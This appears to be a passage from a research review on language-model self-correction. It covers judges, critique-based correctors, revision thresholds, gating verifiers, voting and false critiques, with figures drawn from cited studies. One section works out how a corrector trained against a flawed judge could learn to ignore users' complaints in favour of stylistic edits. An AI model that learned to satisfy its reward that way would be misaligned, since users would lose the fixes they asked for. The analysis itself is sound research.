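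The judge may also miss the same errors as the corrector. To test this, the researchers had Gemini judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had removed the planted fault. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix without feedback, but only 72.2% for faults it could fix only with feedback. Its judgments were therefore less reliable for errors that a model can't find alone, which are the errors for which critiques are most valuable.

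### The risk of rewarding a corrector with such a judge

A corrector trained on these preferences could learn to ignore critiques. Suppose it writes two revisions of each draft, one that fixes what the user complained about and one that only improves the style. The reward is 1 for the revision the judge prefers and 0 for the other, or 0.5 each for a tie. At the rates for Gemini's revisions to real answers, the average reward would be about 0.36 for fixing the problem and 0.64 for improving only the style, so training would make the corrector less likely to act on complaints. At the rates for Qwen's revisions, the averages are 0.57 and 0.43, so training would favor fixing the problem, but only weakly.

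The risk may grow as the corrector improves, because a developer training the best available model has no stronger judge to use. The judge in these experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was much stronger than Qwen and could often spot faults that Qwen had missed. When Qwen judged its own revisions of answers with planted faults, it chose the repaired one 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini.

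Adding a general revision before the one based on feedback didn't solve the problem. Gemini first revised each answer without feedback to improve the style, then revised it again using the feedback. The researchers compared the result with an answer revised twice without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version revised with feedback had removed the planted fault, the judge preferred that version just 34.2% of the time.

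A more promising remedy is to show the judge the critique and ask whether the revision followed it, as the reward model in HelpSteer3 does. But this judge could reward a corrector for following a mistaken critique. Checking separately for new errors would reduce that risk, if the judge can find them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on these judgments, so the effect on a corrector is a prediction. Their selection of complaints may also understate how much feedback helps. They excluded more than half, including those specific to one user, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. A model is least able to anticipate user-specific complaints, and a good corrector should act on them.

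### From machine-written critiques to human ones

A developer who trains a corrector on machine-written critiques needs to know whether it will also respond to critiques from people. A direct test would be to train a corrector on a model's critiques and then give it critiques written by people. None of the studies covered so far includes this test, though others may have.

The table shows who wrote the feedback for some of the correctors that did receive it.

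| Feedback in training | Tested with human feedback | Tested with machine-written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | *NL-EDIT*, partly artificial; *Learning to Repair*; Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues; Saunders and colleagues |
| Written by a model or program | None | Xi and colleagues; Klissarov and colleagues; Cook and colleagues; Paul and colleagues |
| No training on feedback | Olausson and colleagues; Akyürek and colleagues; Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Cupiał and colleagues; *Feedback Friction* |

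The supposed human critic in *REFINER* was an automatic oracle.

The closest evidence comes from Elgohary and colleagues, who trained their corrector on artificial feedback, generated from templates, before training it on feedback from people. Leaving out the artificial examples lowered the share of queries it fixed from 41.2% to 35.0%, so they helped a corrector that people would later use. But they may have helped mainly by teaching the corrector about common errors in queries, since the version without feedback learned nearly everything from the same examples. The templates also copied people's most frequent phrases, which makes the transfer to human feedback easier.

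Two of the other studies looked at the opposite change, from human critiques to machine-written ones. Angelica Chen and colleagues report that feedback from a language model led to far lower pass rates than feedback from people. The model's feedback may have been less accurate, so this doesn't show that its style was the problem. Wang and colleagues left out one comparison because the chatbot they used for drafts wrote comments several times longer than the trained critic's. They considered it impractical to give these comments to a corrector trained on human feedback, but did not test how much the difference would matter.

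General-purpose models can use human critiques without special training. GPT-4 repaired more programs with people's explanations than with its own, and GPT-3 wrote better plans with human critiques than with a trained critic's. A corrector built from such a model starts with this ability, and training on machine-written critiques could strengthen or narrow it.

There are reasons to expect some narrowing. The teachers in RL2F comment only on wrong answers and often explain at length, whereas a user may write only "Nope". Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect of brief feedback using simulated users designed to write short, casual comments. The share of planted faults removed rose by about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen when the comment only identified the problem, and by about 3 and 10 when it said only that the answer was wrong. Both kinds of comment helped less than those that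 explained the fix. A corrector that has learned to rely on detailed critiques might lose more than these untrained models did when the details are missing.

A direct test would need to separate the style of human critiques from their content. An experimenter could collect people's critiques of a set of drafts and have a model rewrite each one in the style of the machine-written training critiques, without adding information. The corrector would revise the same drafts with both versions, before and after its training. Suppose it repairs 40 of 100 wrong drafts with either version before training, and afterwards repairs 58 with the rewritten critiques but only 44 with the originals. Most of the improvement would then depend on the style of the training critiques. If it repaired 58 with both, the improvement would carry over to critiques written by people. The critiques could come from the comments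 released with HelpSteer3, and the control would be an unrelated human critique or none.

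## Deciding whether to revise, and the cost of spoiling correct answers

A critic can object to a draft that is already right, and a corrector that acts on the objection may make it wrong. Models can also spoil correct answers when they critique their own work. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer 1,025 college-level questions about materials science, look for problems in their own answers, and revise. Revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. Most of the other cases involved needless changes to rounding, new calculation errors or confused facts.

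The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the drafts were right, and that revision repaired about 14% of the wrong drafts and spoiled about 10% of the right ones. Accuracy still fell, because there were about twice as many right drafts as wrong ones. It fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, where more drafts were wrong.

### When a draft is worth revising

The one-round identity for accuracy also gives a rule for a single draft. If the draft has probability q of being wrong, revising it adds qr to the chance of a right answer through repair and takes away (1 − q)h through damage. Revision therefore helps only when

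q > h/(r + h).

With a repair rate of r = 0.3 and a damage rate of h = 0.1, revising a draft helps only if its chance of being wrong is above 25%. This threshold always equals 1 minus the accuracy that repeated revision approaches in the long run. Revising a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 84%, while revising one with a 60% chance of being wrong raises it from 40% to 54%. At the rates in *MatSciBench*, the threshold is about 42%, and only 33% of the drafts were wrong, so revising all of them was bound to lower accuracy.

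This rule gives spoiling a correct answer the same weight as repairing a wrong one. Zhang, who tested self-revision in 29 open models, gives spoiled answers a separate weight. If spoiling an answer is three times as bad as repairing one is good, h is multiplied by three in the formula, and the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 50%. Accounting for the computation that a revision uses raises the threshold further.

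The system also has to estimate q, the chance that a draft is wrong. If 60 of 100 drafts have a 10% chance of being wrong and the other 40 have a 60% chance, 70 are right on average. Revising only the 40 doubtful drafts raises the expected number of right answers to 75.6. An overconfident model that estimates each chance of error at a third of its true value gets about 3% and 20%, so it revises nothing and stays at 70. An underconfident model that estimates the 10% chance as 30% revises everything and reaches 72.

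An inaccurate estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true chance. A model that halves both chances, to 5% and 30%, still makes the best decision for every draft. A developer can also correct for overconfidence by moving the threshold. For the first model, any threshold between 3% and 20% would separate the two groups, though finding one requires drafts with known answers.

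Even a perfect estimate of q may not be enough to decide whether to revise, because r and h vary from draft to draft. A model may be nearly certain that its answer to a hard problem is wrong and still have almost no chance of fixing it. If r is 0.01 and h is 0.1, revising raises expected accuracy only when the draft is more than 91% likely to be wrong.

### How the prompt and the task change the threshold

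Zhang tested five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. All five prompts started from the same first answers. Two urged the model to keep its answer, two urged it to change, and a neutral one told it to change only if the passage clearly contradicted the answer. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. Pushing harder for change spoiled more additional right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The threshold predicts this, because models usually get about 80% to 90% of first answers right on BoolQ, so most extra changes fall on right answers. The results have no error margins.

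The task matters at least as much. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers to several kinds of problem. One was SAT, in which the model must make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Solutions can be hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. The other tests included BBEH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge.

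The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with rates and thresholds calculated from the published shares of changed answers.

| Test | Wrong drafts | Repair rate | Damage rate | Threshold | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 24% | 74% | 0% | 0% | +18.0 points |
| BBEH, open-ended | 71% | 14% | 24% | 63% | +3.2 points |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 points |
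| Humanity's Last Exam | 89% | 12% | 77% | 86% | +2.5 points |

On SAT, the model corrected most of its wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. Stav and colleagues don't compare revision with a fresh attempt, so some of the corrections may come from trying again. But a model that is right 76% of the time would have spoiled some right answers by starting over, so the model could evidently distinguish which answers to keep.

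The last row is much less encouraging than the gain in accuracy suggests. The percentages fit a set of 200 questions, on which the model spoiled 17 of its 22 right answers and repaired 22 of its 178 wrong ones. Stav and colleagues report damage as a share of all questions, which gives only 8.5% here. Many of the right answers may have been lucky guesses that the model had no basis for keeping. Even so, a corrector with these rates would spoil most of a better generator's right answers.

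Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers to each type of BBEH puzzle could be checked. The types rated easier to check gained more from revision, with a correlation of 0.65. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. No other model showed this pattern.

### Predicting useful revisions in advance

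A separate verifier can act as a gate, reading each draft and sending only some of them to the corrector. If the gate sends a share s of the wrong drafts and a share f of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − A)sr − Afh.

If 70% of drafts are right and the corrector is the same as before (r = 0.3, h = 0.1), revising every draft adds 2 points. A gate that sends the corrector 80% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones adds 5.8 points. A gate that chooses at random, so that s equals f, only reduces the effect of revising everything.

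Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether a model should revise its first response. The classifiers used only information from that response, such as its length, its format and the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. They were trained on questions with known answers, where Zhang could tell whether each revision had helped or done harm. Zhang compared each classifier with two simpler policies, keeping every draft and revising every draft. The tests included BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, where the model must judge whether a set of correlations justifies a causal claim.

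| Test | Models for which revising everything lowered accuracy | Gates that beat both simple policies |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 19 of 25 |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 5 of 25 |

The gates worked best where revising every answer did the most harm. On BoolQ, revising everything lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising everything raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%, which shows that a cautious gate can lose far more accuracy by blocking repairs than it preserves by preventing damage.

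A gate sometimes adds little to revising everything. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a repair rate of 35.0% and a damage rate of 19.1%, so revising every draft would raise accuracy if more than about 35% of drafts were wrong, and 83% were. Revising everything raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%, and the gate reached 43.6%. If Zhang's separate counts describe the same run, the gate blocked 20 of the 44 harmful changes but also 12 of the 381 repairs. The starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B got 71.0% right in tests by Yang and colleagues. Much of the gain from revising may therefore come from the way Zhang elicited or scored the first answers.

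Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tuned and tested on separate questions. Many of the gains are also tiny. The median gate beat the first answers by 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause.

### Choosing between a draft and its revisions

A system can also revise every draft and then decide which version to keep. This takes more computation than a gate, but the selector has the revision as input, so it can reject a bad one even if the draft looked doubtful.

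In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used this approach with Llama-2 models on school mathematics, training two kinds of corrector. A global corrector reads the problem and the draft and may rewrite the whole solution. A local corrector also receives a marker in front of the first faulty step, and it continues from the last correct one. If the error is in the draft's final line, the local corrector can fix it without redoing the rest. If the error is in a division that the model nearly always gets wrong, the local corrector has to attempt it again, while the global corrector can try a method that avoids it.

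All the training data came from the models' own solutions and the answer key. For the global corrector, the researchers paired wrong solutions with correct solutions to the same problem. For the local corrector, they paired a wrong solution with a successful continuation from the step before its first error.

The system must decide where to place the marker and which final answer to choose. An outcome reward model, which estimates whether a solution will end in the right answer, is poorly suited to placing the marker. If the generator usually fails at division, the reward model predicts failure from the start of a division problem and may flag a step that contains no mistake. Havrilla and colleagues therefore trained a stepwise version. They sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step sound if any of them reached the right answer. With the 13-billion-parameter model on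 GSM8K, the stepwise version classified 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for the outcome model. It was less accurate on final answers, at 80% compared with 85%, so the researchers used it only to place the marker.

The global correctors learned how to revise drafts but not how to tell which drafts needed revising. When they revised every draft, they raised accuracy by at most 1 point, and one of them lowered it. When the researchers applied them only to wrong drafts, accuracy rose by an average of 10 points on GSM8K and 8 on SVAMP.

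On GSM8K, where 53% of the larger model's drafts were correct, the global corrector repaired 28.1% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose by at most 1 point, so the corrector must also have spoiled at least 23% of the correct drafts. At those rates, revising every draft improves accuracy only if more than about 45% of drafts are wrong, and 47% were.

The local corrector repaired 28.3% of the wrong drafts, but these were often not the ones the other corrector repaired, and at least one of the two succeeded on 41.2%. In the full system, the outcome reward model scores the draft and both revisions, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. This raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. A perfect selector would have reached about 72%, so selection mistakes lowered accuracy by around 7 points.

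Choosing among three candidates would help even without revision. As a control, Havrilla and colleagues had the same reward model choose among three independent solutions. Revision beat this control by about 8 points on GSM8K, but the control was much more competitive on SVAMP. So the gain came from more than having extra candidates, at least on GSM8K, the harder test.

The reward model could instead have been used to decide which drafts to revise, with the global corrector as the only corrector. If the reward model flagged 85% of wrong drafts and 15% of right ones, in line with its overall accuracy, and the corrector's rates stayed the same as above, accuracy would have risen to about 62%. This setup might therefore give most of the full system's benefit without writing two revisions of every draft.

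### Voting among revised answers

Voting limits the harm from spoiling correct answers, and it doesn't require a verifier. In *Refining Over Resampling*, a model writes eight solutions to each problem and revises each one four times. In each round, it rewrites the solution, criticizes it and corrects it. It then takes the most common final answer. If six of the eight solutions are right and revision spoils one of them, the most common answer is still correct.

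Individual solutions changed most in the early rounds. For some models and rounds, the correction step spoiled more solutions than it repaired, but the majority answer still changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Voting works only if the solutions aren't all wrong on the same problems. After four rounds, the eight solutions still included at least two different answers on 80% to 97% of problems, depending on the model.

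On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with a vote among eight unrevised solutions. The critique accounts for little of the difference, because the method still reached 55.6% when the corrector didn't receive one. The first answers were also unusually weak. A single answer was right 26.2% of the time, while Jiang and colleagues measured 53.2% for a Qwen2.5-1.5B model on the same kind of test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 75.0% and reached 79.0% with ordinary voting and 81.6% with this method.

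Both sides of this comparison start with eight solutions, but generating them without revision takes 8 model calls, while the full method takes 104. If eight solutions take eight times as much computation as one, the published totals imply that revision used roughly 6 to 34 times the computation of ordinary voting, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that they did not give voting equal computation, so the results don't show that revision is the better use of it. More rounds of revision didn't reliably raise scores. On 40 competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% with two rounds and 40.0% with five.

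### Training a model to judge its own answers

Training can teach the corrector itself to decide whether to revise, as PAG does by rewarding correct verdicts. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, trained a model to evaluate its own answer, revise it, and decide when to stop. In *ReVISE* (2025), the model finishes its reasoning and then writes a special token that either ends the answer or starts a revision. Training first teaches the model to judge, using pairs of right and wrong solutions, and then to correct. *S²R* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution, trying again only if the check finds a mistake.

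A self-judging model needs no second system and can use everything it knows about the problem, but its judgment and its answer may share the same mistake. For example, in *MatSciBench*, 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were repeated. Checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly the same knowledge as writing it, unlike checking a solution to a Boolean satisfiability problem.

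The reward determines how cautious such a model becomes. SCoRe penalizes spoiling a right answer. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also penalizes revisions that leave a right answer right. Its reward includes a bonus for repairing a wrong answer, a mild penalty for failing to repair one, a penalty for such unnecessary revisions, and a strong penalty for spoiling a right answer. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

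These penalties can raise the threshold well above the one that maximizes accuracy. As an example with invented weights, suppose a right final answer earns 1, and revising adds 1 for a repair, −0.1 for a failed repair, −0.3 for an unnecessary revision and −1 for a spoiled answer. With r = 0.3 and h = 0.1, revising a wrong draft earns 0.53 more on average than keeping it, and revising a right draft earns 0.47 less. The model then maximizes its expected reward by revising only drafts with more than a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 25% for maximum accuracy. The higher threshold saves computation, but the model misses the repairs it would have made by revising drafts between the two thresholds.

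### When an outside critique is wrong

An outside critique gives the corrector new evidence about whether the draft is wrong, but the critique may be wrong too. If the draft is right, any critique that claims an error in the answer is false, so the damage rate after such critiques measures how often false critiques mislead the corrector.

In the earlier example of mistaken objections, a user objected to all 20 of a model's wrong answers and to 40 of its 80 right ones. A corrector that tends to accept objections might repair 60% of the wrong answers and spoil 50% of the right ones the user objected to, for 12 repairs and 20 spoiled answers. A corrector that checks each objection might repair 50% and spoil 10%, for 10 repairs and 4 spoiled answers. The second corrector makes 2 fewer repairs but spoils 16 fewer right answers. A test that uses only wrong drafts with true critiques would favor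 the first corrector, because it can't detect spoiled answers.

By the same threshold formula, the trusting corrector improves accuracy only if more than 45% of the objections are justified (0.5/1.1), while the other corrector improves it if more than 17% are (0.1/0.6).

A corrector trained only on wrong drafts with accurate critiques is never rewarded for leaving a draft unchanged. RL2F has this gap because its teacher comments only after a wrong answer. The correctors in *GLoRe* were also trained only on wrong drafts, and the global corrector spoiled at least 23% of the correct drafts it received. It was given no critiques, so the rate could be higher for a corrector that also receives a confident but false one.

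Adding right drafts to the training data reduces the damage but usually also reduces repairs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with Llama2-7B, it roughly halved the damage rate and lowered the repair rate by about a fifth, which is worthwhile when more than about a third of the drafts are right. It can also eliminate repairs along with the damage, as it did in one version of Pair-SFT. Self-corrective learning used a gentler method, in which the feedback "Correct." meant that the corrector should leave a program unchanged.

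None of these examples includes a false critique, so they teach a corrector to recognize correct drafts but not to reject bad feedback. The COBALT experiments with false test results did teach models to reject bad feedback, but accuracy on ordinary problems fell slightly. The drop could be larger with written critiques, because a vague objection is harder to check than a test result, which a corrector can often compare with the problem statement.

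The mixture of true and false critiques in training also matters. Suppose the trusting corrector can't tell them apart, and a third of the critiques in its training are false. Since two thirds are true, above the 45% it needs, training will reward it for always complying. If only a third of users' critiques are true, the same habit will lower accuracy. Raising the share of false critiques in training would only make it comply less often with true and false critiques alike. To do better, the corrector has to learn to check what a critique claims.

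A geometry problem in *Refining Over Resampling* shows what such checking might look like, although the critique comes from the model itself. The solution reaches the right answer, 28°, by a faulty argument. The critique objects to the argument but proposes the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The correction replaces the faulty argument with a different one that also gives 28°, and it leaves out the proposed equation, which would have spoiled the answer.
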